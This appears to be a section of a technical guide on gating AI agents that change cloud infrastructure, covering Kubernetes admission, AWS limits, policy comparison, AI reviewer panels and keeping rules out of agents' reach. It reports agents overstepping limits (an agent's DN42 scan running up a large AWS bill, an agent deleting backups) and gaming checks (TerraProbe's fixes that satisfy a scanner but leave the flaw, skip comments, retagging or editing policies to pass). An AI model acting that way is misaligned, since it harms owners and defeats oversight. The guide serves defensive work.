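In Kubernetes, all ordinary changes go through one API server. It identifies the caller, checks the caller's permissions, runs the admission checks and then stores the change. The same admission checks apply whether a change comes from Terraform, a deployment tool or an agent typing commands. These checks can use the caller's name and both the old and new versions of an object.

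Suppose the shop ran its database in a cluster. The database would keep its data on a disk obtained through a persistent volume claim, and deleting the claim often deletes the disk. The following ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, a type of rule built into the API server, would let only one user delete claims in the shop's namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
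metadata:
  name: keep-shop-disks
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: shop
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["DELETE"]
      resources: ["persistentvolumeclaims"]
  validations:
  - expression: "request.userInfo.username == 'emergency-admin'"
    message: "Only the emergency user may delete the shop's disks."
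```

According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, a policy has no effect until a second object, called a binding, puts it into force. The policy's `failurePolicy` setting, which defaults to `Fail`, applies only when the rule can't run properly, for instance because of an error in its expression. The binding controls the response to a request that breaks the rule. If the binding only warns or writes to the audit log, Kubernetes will allow a deletion that breaks the rule, even when `failurePolicy` is `Fail`.

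Gatekeeper and Kyverno are separate programs that the API server calls before it accepts a change. Gatekeeper uses Rego, so a team can apply what it learned from writing plan rules. Both programs can compare a request with other objects in the cluster, which the built-in policies can do only to a limited extent. If the program doesn't respond, the API server must either refuse the request or let it through. Kyverno's schema, reproduced in *validatingpolicy v1*, makes refusal the default. Gatekeeper's standard installation has long let such requests through, and has left deletions unchecked unless the owner turns that check on. Both tools can also exempt whole namespaces, so an owner should make sure the agent can't work in an exempt one.

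Anyone who can delete a policy can remove its protection, and an ordinary ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can't guard itself. Kubernetes (2026) announced a feature that loads policies from files on the API server's disk. Nobody can remove these policies through the API, and they can protect other policies from deletion. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* lists the feature as alpha, an early test stage, and off by default in version 1.36. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, the owner has to configure each API server separately. Customers of managed clusters generally can't put files on the API server's disk, so they have to restrict who may edit policies.

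Admission control doesn't cover reads or what happens inside a running container. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that wants to free disk space and finds a directory called `/backups/active/`. The agent takes "active" to mean backups in progress and deletes the database's only restore points by running a command inside a container. A policy could forbid the agent from opening connections into containers, but once a shell is open, the API server doesn't check what the agent types.

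He and Yu also tested fixed OPA rules on simulated changes to clusters, databases and permissions. The rules approved 34.7% of the unsafe changes, mostly because the danger depended on circumstances that weren't in the request. He and Yu wrote both the rules and the scenarios, so another policy could do much better or worse. But the result suggests that repeating a rule in the cloud mainly helps by checking changes that reach the same resource by other routes. The second copy will still miss a mistake if neither copy has the information needed to detect it.

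A cluster's rules also apply only inside the cluster. The shop's disk would be an AWS resource, and someone with cloud credentials could delete it without contacting Kubernetes. The owner would need both the admission policy and an SCP.

### Limits that hold when every rule was wrong

Deletion protection is a setting on the database. While it is on, Amazon's database service rejects requests to delete the database, even from a caller with every permission. It also interrupts a Terraform replacement that would delete the old database first. Azure's resource locks provide similar protection.

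Deletion protection works well against accidents, but anyone who can modify the database can turn it off, much as an agent can remove `prevent_destroy`. The shop's plan policy lets the agent update databases, and nothing yet stops it from changing this setting. The owner should add `"deletion_protection": [true]` to the list of accepted values, and deny database modifications to every role except the pipeline's writing role and the emergency role.

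If the owner keeps backups in a separate account, the production account should be able to add copies there but not delete them. The copies also need an encryption key that belongs to the backup account, because if they depend on a key in the production account, deleting that key would make them unreadable. AWS's backup service can lock copies so that nobody, including the root user, can delete them before a set date.

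AWS quotas limit another kind of damage by capping how much of many resources an account can use in each region, including the number of virtual processors (vCPUs) in ordinary servers. The quota applies whatever the agent's reason for starting a server. But a `RequestServiceQuotaIncrease` call can raise the quota, and DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026) subjects that call to approval and a hard cap. The shop's SCP reserves the call for the emergency role.

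The quota should be high enough for the expected peak, or it can block a legitimate expansion on the busiest day of the year. The vCPU quota applies to each region separately, so the owner should also use an SCP or permissions boundary to block access to regions the company doesn't use.

### The DN42 bill

In May 2026, an agent ran up a large AWS bill while trying to map DN42, a private network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the agent's first request, posted on 9 May, in which the agent asked the network's volunteers to register it and mentioned that its AWS key would expire the following week.

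tutorialoflife's *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026) retells the rest from Lan Tian's post. The agent proposed hourly scans of an address range so large that no scan could finish, and started five `m8g.12xlarge` servers for the job. It then reminded the volunteers that the servers were waiting and costing money. Some of them deliberately prolonged the conversation to increase its costs.

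The operator stopped the agent within 24 hours, writing "the cost too high and much charges on card", and promised in the same message to start a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key. An email on 10 May, apparently from the same person, gave the bill as $6,531.30 and asked for donations. The operator later said that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894. Both figures come only from the operator, who was asking for money, and tutorialoflife did not verify them.

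The five servers account for only part of the total, since at roughly $2 to $3 an hour each they would cost at most about $360 in a day. Data transfer out of AWS (egress) probably accounts for much of the rest, as Lan Tian's post has a section on "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic".

| Control | When it would have acted | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| vCPU quota of 32 | at launch | refuses each server, since each has 48 vCPUs |
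| Boundary that allows only small server types | at launch | refuses each server |
| Alarm on vCPU use | within minutes | tells the operator |
| Budget alert or anomaly email | hours later | tells the operator |
| Key expiry | the following week | none |

Only the quota and the boundary would have taken effect before the agent spent anything. An SCP might not have helped, because a hobbyist's only account is either outside any organisation or likely to be the management account, and SCPs apply to neither. The quota and the boundary don't limit data transfer directly, so the agent could still have started smaller servers and run up charges for the data they sent, although those servers would have had less network capacity. A boundary that required approval to start any server would have prevented those charges too.

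An ordinary AWS budget only sends a message and doesn't limit spending. tutorialoflife gives a command that creates one and adds that the alarm doesn't stop the agent. AWS's anomaly detection also sends an email, and DevToCash's *Build an AWS Cost Anomaly Agent* (2026) describes how busy teams archive the emails without acting on them.

An AWS budget can trigger an automatic action, such as applying a policy that blocks new servers. But AWS updates billing data only a few times a day, so the action could have come after the agent had spent much of the money. Blocking new servers also leaves existing ones running. The budget action that stops servers applies only to those the owner selected in advance, which wouldn't include any the agent had just created. To stop those, the owner would need a small program that finds them and shuts them down when an alarm goes off.

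### One deletion through every layer

Suppose an engineer asks an agent on a laptop to remove an old test database. The agent picks `database-07`, the shop's production database, and sends the deletion straight to AWS using the engineer's everyday role. The table shows what each layer would do if the request reached it.

| Layer | Response | When it would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Plan rules | none, since there is no plan | any direct call |
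| CloudFormation Hook | none, since CloudFormation isn't involved | any direct call to the database service |
| Kubernetes admission | none, since the database is outside the cluster | any call to AWS |
| SCP | refuse | the database is in the management account, or the caller has the emergency role |
| Permissions boundary | refuse | nobody attached one to this role |
| Role's own permissions | allow | the engineer's role is too broad |
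| Deletion protection | refuse | the caller can turn it off first |
| vCPU quota | none, since a deletion uses no processors | any deletion |
| Backup in another account | keeps a copy | the copy is old or nobody can restore it |

The SCP and the boundary each explicitly deny the request, and either denial is enough to block it. If both were missing, the agent would get an error about deletion protection. It might then turn the protection off and try again, which would work if the engineer's role can modify databases.

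If the same mistake came through the pipeline, the plan rule against deleting stored data would stop it earlier. If somebody had removed that rule, Terraform would send the deletion under the pipeline's writing role and the SCP would deny it, which could leave the rest of the plan half-finished.

If none of these limits blocked the deletion, the shop would restore the database from the copy in its backup account. If that copy were made each night at 2 a.m. and the database were deleted at 5 p.m., the shop would lose 15 hours of orders. Copying the database every hour would reduce the loss to an hour at most, but would raise the storage bill somewhat.

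## When a change passes the check but defeats its purpose

A gate can run as designed and still accept a harmful change if the owner wrote the wrong rule. Condition 4, that the rules express the owner's intent, can fail when a rule checks the wording of a file but the owner cares about who can read, change or reach something after the change. Enforcing the same rule again inside the cloud would miss the same harmful changes.

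### Wording and effect

Suppose the shop's server shows product images from a storage bucket, and its permission policy contains this statement:

```json
{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject", "Resource": "*"}
```

An access policy statement lets a shop's server read every file in every bucket the shop owns, including the invoices. A scanner flags the statement because its `Resource` field is a bare asterisk, and the owner asks an agent to clear the finding. The agent could name only the image bucket, which would protect the invoices, or write a longer pattern that still matches every bucket. Either edit clears the finding, because the scanner's rule checks only the text of the field, not which buckets it matches.

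Policy checks on firewall rules can have the same weakness. A check that rejects the single address range covering the whole internet may accept two ranges that together cover it. An owner can look for such gaps by running each check on saved plans that create the same exposure in different ways.

An agent can make an edit that passes the check but leaves the danger in place, without intending to deceive anyone. Its task ends when the error message disappears, so it tries edits until one works, and usually more edits remove the message than remove the danger. If the agent has only the rule's name, it may not know whether its edit removed the danger. Engineers in a hurry do the same thing, but an agent can try more edits in an hour.

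### Repairs that satisfied only the scanner

Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) tried to measure how often this happens in *TerraProbe*. They used 28 Terraform modules, each with one planted AWS defect, and 68 real modules from public GitHub repositories. Three models, all old by now (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), each produced 96 repairs, 288 in total. The prompt contained the whole file and the number, name and location of one finding from Checkov, an open-source scanner, but didn't explain the purpose of the check. It asked for a minimal patch for that finding only, and each model had one attempt at each repair.

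The researchers then put every repair through five automated checks. For Gemini, their main model, the results were:

| Check | What it tests | Repairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Target finding | Checkov no longer reports the finding | 80 of 96 (83.3%) |
| Whole scanner | Checkov reports nothing at all | 10 of 96 (10.4%) |
| Validation | the file is structurally correct | 87 of 96 (90.6%) |
| Plan | Terraform can produce a plan, using made-up credentials | 38 of 96 (39.6%) |
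| Plan comparison | the new plan can be set against the original one | 37 of 96 (38.5%) |

The two lowest scores are poor measures of repair quality. A file may have had other findings before the repair, and the prompt told the models to leave unrelated resources alone. Many of the real modules also couldn't produce a plan before a model edited them, because the test environment lacked things they depended on. When the researchers added supporting files, called a scaffold, the number of real-world repairs that reached the plan comparison rose from 14 to 45.

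People then judged whether each of the 37 comparable repairs had removed the danger. All 23 repairs of planted defects had. Of the 14 real-world repairs, three had removed the danger, ten had cleared the finding but left the flaw in place, and one had not cleared the finding. GPT-4o cleared the finding but left the flaw in place in nine of 14 repairs, and Claude did so in eight of 14.

The paper calls these repairs "deceptive fixes", but it defines the term by the outcome. Alsaid and colleagues saw no evidence of deliberate evasion, and had no records of the models' reasoning to check for it.

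According to the paper, nine of Gemini's ten cases involved permission policies with a wildcard. In one, the model split a broad statement in two, gave the first part exact addresses and left the wildcard in the second. In another, it kept the wildcard but cut the permitted actions from full control of AWS's permission system to read-only access, which reduced the danger without removing it. In the tenth case, the model moved a placeholder credential into a conditional expression, where other code could still reach it.

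Alsaid and colleagues offer three explanations, none of which they tested. Models may have learned from public code in which people satisfied Checkov by rearranging text. The check may test something narrower than the policy behind it. Or the prompt may have given the models too little information. An owner can easily act on the last explanation by stating the check's purpose in the refusal message. For example, "This server may read product images only" gives an agent more information than "Resource must not be an asterisk".

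### How much weight the result can bear

Ten deceptive fixes in 14 repairs is a rate of 71.4%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 45.4% to 88.3%. Of the 31 judged repairs that the scaffolded run added, 28 removed the danger, three failed to clear the finding and none was a deceptive fix. Since 14 and 31 make 45, these 31 probably came from the modules that only the scaffold made testable. If so, the rate of deceptive fixes across all the real-world repairs is ten in 45, or 22%.

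The other two models don't add much confirmation either, because they repaired the same modules, and one awkward check could have tripped up all three. Some of their figures also can't be right. The paper reports that a new Checkov finding was introduced by 80.0% of GPT-4o's nine deceptive fixes and 85.7% of Claude's eight, but no whole number of cases out of nine or eight gives those percentages.

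A larger problem is that the paper's description of the check behind the nine wildcard cases doesn't match Checkov's own index. The paper says the check, CKV2_AWS_11, looks for wildcards in permission policies. The index lists CKV2_AWS_11 as "Ensure VPC flow logging is enabled in all VPCs", which tests whether a private network keeps a record of its traffic. It lists the wildcard checks as CKV_AWS_355 and CKV_AWS_356. Palo Alto Networks, which maintains Checkov, also has a rule with the matching number in a commercial product, and its *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* rates that rule as low severity.

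The researchers may have studied nine real wildcard cases and printed the wrong check number. If the number is right, the models were asked to fix missing traffic logs, and the paper's account of the permissions describes something other than the requested repair. A flow log usually needs a role that can write to a logging service, and people often copy a sample role that contains a wildcard. That might explain why nine of the ten repairs introduced a new finding, but it doesn't fit the paper's description of the files before the repair, which already mentions wildcards. The stored prompts would show which repair the models were asked to make.

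TerraProbe is a useful description of how a repair can go wrong, but an owner shouldn't quote its 71% figure as a failure rate for agents until somebody checks its findings.

As a remedy, Alsaid and colleagues suggest a short filter that counts wildcard statements in a plan. They say it catches all nine cases, but they derived that figure from their own descriptions of the cases. One description mentions a bucket policy, and the filter would skip an ordinary bucket policy because it reads only resource types whose names contain `aws_iam_`. If Terraform doesn't yet know a policy's text, the filter treats the policy as empty and counts zero wildcards. It also looks only for the bare asterisk, so it is another rule that checks how a policy is worded.

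### Two scanners with different verdicts

Some owners avoid writing rules by requiring a clean report from a well-known scanner. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, show how much the result then depends on the choice of scanner. They asked seven models to write Terraform for 17 tasks involving storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks, and ran two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, on every structurally valid result. The most detailed prompts named the scanners' checks and the settings those checks require. With those prompts, the three commercial models scored as follows:

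| Model | Passed Checkov | Passed Trivy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 of 134 (23.1%) | 124 of 134 (92.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 106 (1.9%) | 84 of 106 (79.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 146 (1.4%) | 24 of 146 (16.4%) |

The paper labels the model "Claude Opus 4", but the endpoint listed is for Claude Opus 4.5. The other four models were small open ones, and almost nothing they wrote passed either scanner. When the prompt didn't mention security, the three commercial models produced no configurations that passed Checkov and only 11 that passed Trivy.

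Much of the gap arises because the researchers ignored Trivy's low-severity findings but counted every Checkov failure. With the detailed prompts, every configuration that passed Checkov also passed Trivy, so Checkov was the stricter test.

A stricter policy isn't always safer, however. The Checkov checks that failed most often were for event notifications on storage buckets (583 failures) and for copying buckets to another region (534). Vargas and colleagues also count 229 failures of CKV2_AWS_11, which they too describe as flow logging. The shop doesn't need a notification every time somebody uploads a product photo. A second copy of every photo would help if a whole region failed, but it would add to the storage bill and wouldn't keep anybody out. An agent told to make Checkov pass would probably add both the notifications and the copies.

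A change can also fail a check because of the scanner's limits. GPT-5.4's output passed Trivy 51 times with general security advice but only 24 times with the detailed prompt. Vargas and colleagues explain that the detailed prompt led the model to write more elaborate encryption, with dependencies that Trivy couldn't resolve.

The models improved when they received the scanners' reports and had one chance to revise. GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, while its rate on Checkov reached only 2.8%. The benchmark didn't test whether the revised configurations still did what the task asked, so some of the gain may be the kind TerraProbe describes.

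A scanner's list is general advice for thousands of companies, so it can't include a rule that this shop's web server shouldn't read invoices. The owner should go through the list once, keep the checks that protect something the shop cares about, and write down the reason for each. The agent can use the rest as hints.

### Comparing what two policies allow

For permissions, an owner can test the effect directly. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer includes checks that work out which requests a policy would allow, and they contain no learned model. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* lists three commands:

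- `check-no-new-access` tests whether an updated policy allows anything that an existing one does not.
- `check-access-not-granted` tests whether a policy allows access that the owner has ruled out.
- `check-no-public-access` tests whether a resource's policy can open it to the public.

The engine behind them is Zelkova, which AWS engineers described in a 2018 paper. Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula about a request r, meaning a particular caller, action, resource and set of circumstances. In simplified form:

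P(r) = (some Allow statement matches r) and not (some Deny statement matches r)

An update from P_old to P_new grants new access if at least one request satisfies

P_new(r) and not P_old(r)

A solver then either finds such a request or proves that none exists. It does this without trying requests one at a time, because there are far too many. If it proves that none exists, the new policy grants nothing extra, however the agent has arranged the text.

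Suppose the server's policy now covers only the image bucket, `shop-images`. An agent might propose any of these edits:

| Edit | Rule against a bare asterisk | Comparison with the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| Split the statement in two, covering the same images | pass | pass, since access is unchanged |
| Widen the pattern to every bucket starting with `shop-` | pass | fail, since the server could read `shop-invoices` |
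| Allow every bucket, then deny all except `shop-images` | fail | pass, since access is unchanged |

The text rule gets the last two edits wrong, allowing the one that exposes the invoices and blocking one that is clumsy but harmless.

If the old policy is already too broad, an agent can rearrange a wildcard without removing it, and `check-no-new-access` will pass because the new policy allows exactly what the old one did. Alsaid and colleagues recommend comparing permissions before and after a repair, but that helps only if the gate requires a reduction. An owner can test for one by running the command again with the two policies swapped. If it then fails, the old policy allowed something that the new one doesn't, so access has shrunk, though the permissions removed may not be the ones that were too broad.

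A fixed limit is more reliable. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* allows comparison with any reference policy, and AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* links to a collection of samples. The shop's owner could write the broadest policy a web server should ever have and compare every proposal with it. The original wildcard and every rearrangement of it would fail that test.

AWS suggests running the checks in a deployment pipeline, which continues or stops depending on the result. The pipeline has to extract each policy from the Terraform plan, and it should reject any policy whose text isn't known yet. It should also reject the plan if the check returns an error. AWS charges for each new-access check, so it makes sense to run them only on policies that have changed.

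Each comparison covers one policy document, but a role can have several. An agent could attach a ready-made administrator policy to the server's role without changing the document being checked. The allow-list of resource types therefore has to cover policy attachments, and the owner should limit which policies the agent may attach. Passing the check also doesn't prove that the server needs all the access it has. If a new feature needs access that fails the check, a person has to decide whether to raise the access limit.

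### Tracing a connection through the network

Internet exposure is harder to judge from a single setting. Someone outside can connect directly to the shop's database only if the database has a public address, its part of the network has a route to the internet, and two sets of traffic rules allow the connection. The shop's policy blocks this direct path by requiring `publicly_accessible` to be false, but it doesn't cover indirect paths.

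Suppose the owner asks the agent to let the accountant query the database from home. The agent leaves the database private and creates a small relay server, which accepts logins from anywhere and is allowed to connect to the database. This change could pass every rule in the shop's policy, because agents may create servers and the database's protected settings haven't changed. But anyone who gets into the relay can now try passwords on the database.

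Network reachability analysis works out which connections a configuration permits, without sending any traffic. AWS has two such tools. Reachability Analyzer reports whether a connection is possible between two points the owner names and, if not, which component blocks it. Network Access Analyzer searches for every path that breaks a stated requirement, such as "nothing on the internet may reach the database". Like the policy comparison, both tools analyze what the rules and routes permit instead of matching text.

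The owner has to check both the internet's connection to the relay and the relay's connection to the database. The analysis treats these as separate because it has no information about the software that joins them. A better requirement would allow only the web server to connect to the database, so the relay would violate it immediately.

Both tools analyse resources that already exist, so they can't check a Terraform plan. An owner can apply the plan to a copy of the network in a test account and run the analysis there before the change goes to production. This is worth doing for changes to routes and firewalls, but it is too slow for something as minor as a new tag. Running the analysis in production after each apply is easier, but any exposure the change creates would last until somebody closed it.

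### The case for reviewers that use models

Policy comparison and network analysis detect only the problems that somebody has thought to check for. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu argue that many dangerous changes cause problems nobody has written a check for. For example, an agent might replace a database password before the programs that use it have received the new one. The website then goes down, even though the agent had permission and the request was valid. The paper proposes adding a panel of AI reviewers that read the change and its context before it takes effect.

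The agent submits the proposed change with a record of what it read and why it acted. The system scores the possible harm and picks two, four or seven reviewers based on the score. The reviewers come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor, database administrator or backup specialist. Each works in a sealed container with a read-only copy of the relevant facts and no credentials for changing anything. The system adds up the approvals, giving more weight to reviewers with a good record, and requires a higher total for riskier changes. A confident objection from a reviewer in a critical role blocks the change whatever the total.

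Unlike in He and Yu's weighted sum, low scores on other terms can't offset irreversibility here, because only the largest term counts:

R_base = max(B × P, γI, λD)

R = 1 − (1 − R_base)(1 − ηU)

All the scores and weights lie between 0 and 1. Suppose deleting the shop's small database scores 0.1 for the share of infrastructure affected (B), 0.5 for privilege (P), 1 for irreversibility (I), 0.8 for data sensitivity (D) and 0.2 for uncertainty (U), and the weights γ, λ and η are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The largest term is then 0.9, from irreversibility, and uncertainty raises the final score to 0.91.

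He and Yu tested the panel on 120 unsafe and 250 safe changes, running each one five times:

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed OPA rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel's 0.3% is about two runs out of 600. A typical review took 1.5 to 4 seconds and cost at most 8 cents on average, which is acceptable for infrastructure changes. Adding votes didn't help when every reviewer was the same compact model, so the benefit seems to come from reviewers that make different mistakes. In a simulation where the reviewers tended to fail together, the mixed panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

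The comparison favours the panel because it received the state of the system and the agent's evidence, while the OPA rules received only the structured request. He and Yu also assigned the correct answers with fixed tests of the state, the change and the evidence, and two authors then checked those answers. A fixed program with the panel's information could therefore have scored almost perfectly. The result is good evidence that a gate needs more context, but weaker evidence that it needs a model to interpret that context. The best argument for the panel is that real companies haven't written a test for every hazard.

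### What happens to the fixed verdict

One objection is that the decision again rests on learned judgement, which the gate was supposed to avoid. He and Yu largely accept this. The signatures prove that the selected reviewers voted on this exact change, but not that the reviewers were right. He and Yu also note that a model update can alter the reviewers' behaviour, and that hostile text in a log or a proposal may still influence a vote.

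Reviewers also read the agent's explanations, so a mistaken agent can mislead them in good faith. They can also wrongly infer that the user consented, as happened in Anthropic's auto mode. An owner can reduce these risks by giving reviewers the user's original request and the plan, but not the agent's argument for the change.

Retries are a further problem because a model may approve a plan it refused a minute earlier. If a single reviewer had an 18.5% chance of approving a particular unsafe change, and each attempt were independent, the chance of approval within five attempts would be 1 − 0.815⁵, or 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. The pipeline should store the verdict for each plan and send the change to a person after a second refusal.

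If reviewers can only block changes that the fixed rules have already accepted, they can't let through anything the rules would have refused. On He and Yu's scenarios, the rules and reviewers together would approve at most 0.3% of unsafe changes and refuse at most 5.2% of safe ones. The 5.2% is the sum of their separate refusal rates for safe changes. The owner would still have to avoid loosening the rules in the belief that the reviewers will catch whatever the rules miss.

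The owner can also turn a good refusal into a fixed rule. For example, if the panel stops a password change because two programs still use the old password, the owner can have the pipeline count such programs and add the number to the policy's input. The rule can then refuse a password change whenever the count is missing or above zero.

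## Keeping rules and exceptions out of the agent's hands

Condition 5 requires that the agent be unable to alter the rules or their exceptions. Suppose the gate refuses a password change because two programs still use the old password. The agent could update the programs and try again, but if it can write to the policy file, it could instead delete the rule, and the change would pass.

A gate admits whatever its policy admits. Let A(P) be the set of plans that a policy P admits. An agent that can only propose plans is limited to A(P). An agent that can also propose new policies can eventually get through any plan in

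A(P₁) ∪ A(P₂) ∪ A(P₃) ∪ …

where P₁, P₂ and so on are all the policies that the reviewer of policy changes would accept. If nobody reviews them, one of those policies admits everything, and the gate limits nothing. If somebody does, the agent's real limit is that person's judgement, however strict the current rules are.

The verdict also depends on exceptions and on the facts that the rules use, so an agent could change it in four ways:

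| What the agent does | Example in the shop | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the rules | removes databases from the list of data stores | no permission to merge policy changes |
| Grants an exception | marks the database replacement as permitted | a separate person grants exceptions |
| Supplies the facts | tags the production database as "test" | facts from a source the agent can't write to |
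| Drafts policy for a person to approve | proposes allowing replacements that turn on encryption | a list of the plans the draft would newly admit |

As with edits that only satisfy a scanner, an agent can do any of these without meaning harm.

### Where exceptions live

Most tools have several ways to make an exception, and different people control each one. The table includes Atlantis, an open-source server that runs Terraform from pull requests (proposed code changes). Atlantis' *Conftest Policy Checking* describes how the server checks each plan against OPA rules.

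| Exception | Who can create it | What the owner should check |
|---|---|---|
| Comment that skips a scanner's check | anyone who can edit the configuration | a person approves each new comment |
| Baseline file of findings to ignore | anyone who can edit the repository | the pipeline uses a copy stored elsewhere |
| Removal of `prevent_destroy` or deletion protection | anyone who can edit the configuration | a rule outside the file also forbids the deletion |
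| Atlantis project file that turns the check off | anyone who can edit that file | the agent can't merge changes to it |
| Atlantis approval of a failed policy | the policy's named owners | no agent is an owner, and nobody approves their own change |
| HCP Terraform override | anyone with the "manage policy overrides" permission | the agent's team lacks it |
| HCP Terraform exclusion of a workspace | people who manage policy sets | the list of exclusions is short and current |
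| Kyverno exception object | anyone whose cluster permissions allow it | only a few people can create one |

The first four are the most exposed because they sit in files that an agent edits as part of its normal work. Checkov's *Suppressing and Skipping Policies* explains that a comment in a resource's block can make Checkov skip a check for that resource. According to Palo Alto Networks' *developer suppressions*, once somebody merges such a comment into the main branch, later proposals and periodic scans no longer flag the problem. The company advises teams to limit each suppression to the smallest piece of code and to review suppressions regularly.

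Published instructions can lead an agent to bypass a check instead of fixing the problem it found. In an example from Tessl's *checkov policy*, a scanner blocks a storage bucket that anyone can read. The developer can get the build to pass by either removing the public access or adding a skip comment with a justification. A person might add the comment only when the bucket should be public, but an agent told to make the build pass could add it because that is the easier of the two accepted options.

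Skip comments don't affect a rule that reads the Terraform plan, which is another reason to put the important limits in plan rules. If a source scanner can also block changes, a short program can search each proposal for new skip comments and reject any that have no matching entry in the owner's list of exceptions.

Atlantis lets an owner restrict which teams may run which commands. If the owner forgets to include the internal `policy_check` command in the list of allowed commands, plans started by hand succeed without a policy check. The owner might not notice, because Atlantis still checks the plans it starts automatically.

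Kyverno keeps exceptions in objects separate from the policies. Kyverno's *Policy Exceptions* recommends this where one team writes the policies and another submits the resources. But it is safe only if permission to create those objects is restricted. Zoller (2023), introducing the feature in Kyverno 1.9, warned that people could create exceptions anywhere in the cluster unless the owner restricted them to one namespace. He treats Kubernetes' own permissions as the minimum control.

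An exception can also be too broad. According to its version 1.11 documentation, Kyverno accepts an asterisk in place of rule names, which exempts a resource from every rule in a policy. Kyverno publishes a sample rule that rejects any exception without a resource name, but the rule's pattern accepts any text of at least one character, so an asterisk would probably satisfy it. An owner who copies the rule should test it with an asterisk as the resource name.

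### When "hard mandatory" can be overridden

A failed hard-mandatory Sentinel rule normally ends the run, but HCP Terraform can be set to allow overrides. It groups rules into policy sets, which have an option labelled "This policy set can be overridden in the event of mandatory failures". HashiCorp explains that this option lets authorised users override any failed check in the set, including hard-mandatory ones, and takes precedence over each policy's own level. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* states that the only way to override a hard-mandatory rule is to remove the policy, which isn't always true in HCP Terraform.

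Whether someone can override a failed rule also depends on how HCP Terraform runs it. In "policy checks" mode, nobody can override a hard-mandatory failure. In the newer "policy evaluations" mode, HashiCorp converts both soft-mandatory and hard-mandatory to a single "mandatory" level, which users with the right permission can override. Florian ran into this while preparing a demonstration for a customer and asked on HashiCorp's forum, in *Hard-mandatory policies can be overridden*, why a hard-mandatory policy had an override.

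To find out whether administrators can override a failed policy check, an owner can submit a plan that should fail and see whether an override button appears for an administrator. The plan has to contain a real change, because HCP Terraform doesn't normally allow overrides on empty plans.

The owner should then check who can override a failed policy check. HashiCorp's *Organization permissions* lists managing policies and managing overrides as separate permissions, so one team can write the rules while another handles urgent failures. The organisation's owners team has both permissions. Permissions add up across teams, and a user gets the highest level that any of their teams grants. An agent in both a restricted team and the owners team therefore has the owners' permissions.

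Some permissions allow an override indirectly. A user who can manage organisation access can change a team's permissions, which may include giving it the override permission. The agent's identity should have neither the override permission nor the permission to manage organisation access.

Overriding a rule for an unusual change is better than editing it, because the policy stays in force for later runs. HashiCorp says the soft-mandatory level is meant to separate privileges and to record that a particular person knowingly overrode a failed rule. That record loses its value if an agent uses an engineer's account, because the override is then logged under the engineer's name.

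### Facts that the agent can change

Even an unchanged rule can give the wrong result if the agent controls the information the rule checks. HashiCorp's *tfrun Sentinel import reference* gives the example of a policy that skips its production rules for any workspace whose name ends in `-dev`. A workspace administrator can avoid those rules by renaming the workspace. Where policy managers and workspace users must be strictly separate, HashiCorp recommends using the policy set's own settings to choose which workspaces the rules cover.

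A policy set can cover the whole organisation, chosen projects or workspaces, or every workspace with a certain tag. HashiCorp warns that users can generally edit workspace data, which includes tags. A user with permission to manage all projects can also move a workspace between projects. It is safer to apply the set to the whole organisation and exclude the test workspaces individually, because the set then covers new and retagged workspaces too.

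The shop could create the same problem for itself. Its policy lets the agent change tags without a person's review. Suppose the owner relaxed the data-store rule to protect only databases tagged "production". In one run, the agent could change the database's tag to "test" because the old tag seemed out of date. The rule would then no longer stop another agent from deleting the database in a later run.

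For every fact a rule uses, the owner should find out who can write it:

| Fact | Source an agent may control | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| The change affects production | tag, variable or workspace name | the cloud account to which the run's credential belongs |
| Who requested the change | name on the commit | the identity that the pipeline authenticated |
| A person approved it | commit message or tag | the pipeline's own approval record |
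| A recent backup exists | the agent's description | a query to the backup account |

If no better source exists for a tag, the policy can block any change to that tag and allow changes to the others. Accepting drift needs the same caution, because an agent that writes a manual change into the configuration files makes it the approved setting.

### A policy repository the agent cannot merge into

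The remedies fit together in one arrangement:

1. Keep the rules, the exceptions and the pipeline's own definition in a separate repository.
2. Give that repository different owners from the infrastructure code.
3. Have the pipeline load one approved version of the rules.
4. Record every exception with a scope, a reason, an owner and an expiry date.
5. Take facts from sources that the agent can't write to.
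6. Before approving a new policy, run old plans through both versions.

The agent can have read access to this repository, because it makes fewer mistakes when it knows the rules. It can also propose changes. GitLab's *Security policy projects* describes the same division for GitLab's own policies, which control code changes and security scans. Developers can propose a policy change, but by default only maintainers and owners can merge it. GitLab suggests putting the policy project in its own group where possible, so that fewer people inherit access, and requiring extra approvals for policy changes.

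The links between the rules and the systems they cover also need protection. In GitLab, anyone with the right permission can unlink the policy project, and its rules then stop applying. GitLab also limits how many policies of each type can be used, with a default of five. If an administrator lowers the limit below the number in use, GitLab stops enforcing the policies past the limit, even though nobody has edited a rule.

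In HCP Terraform, policy sets can be Terraform resources of the type `tfe_policy_set`, so an agent's configuration could include a change to the rules used to check it. The shop's allow-list would block this change because the type isn't on it. The token that the pipeline uses for ordinary changes should also lack permission to manage policies, in case somebody widens the list.

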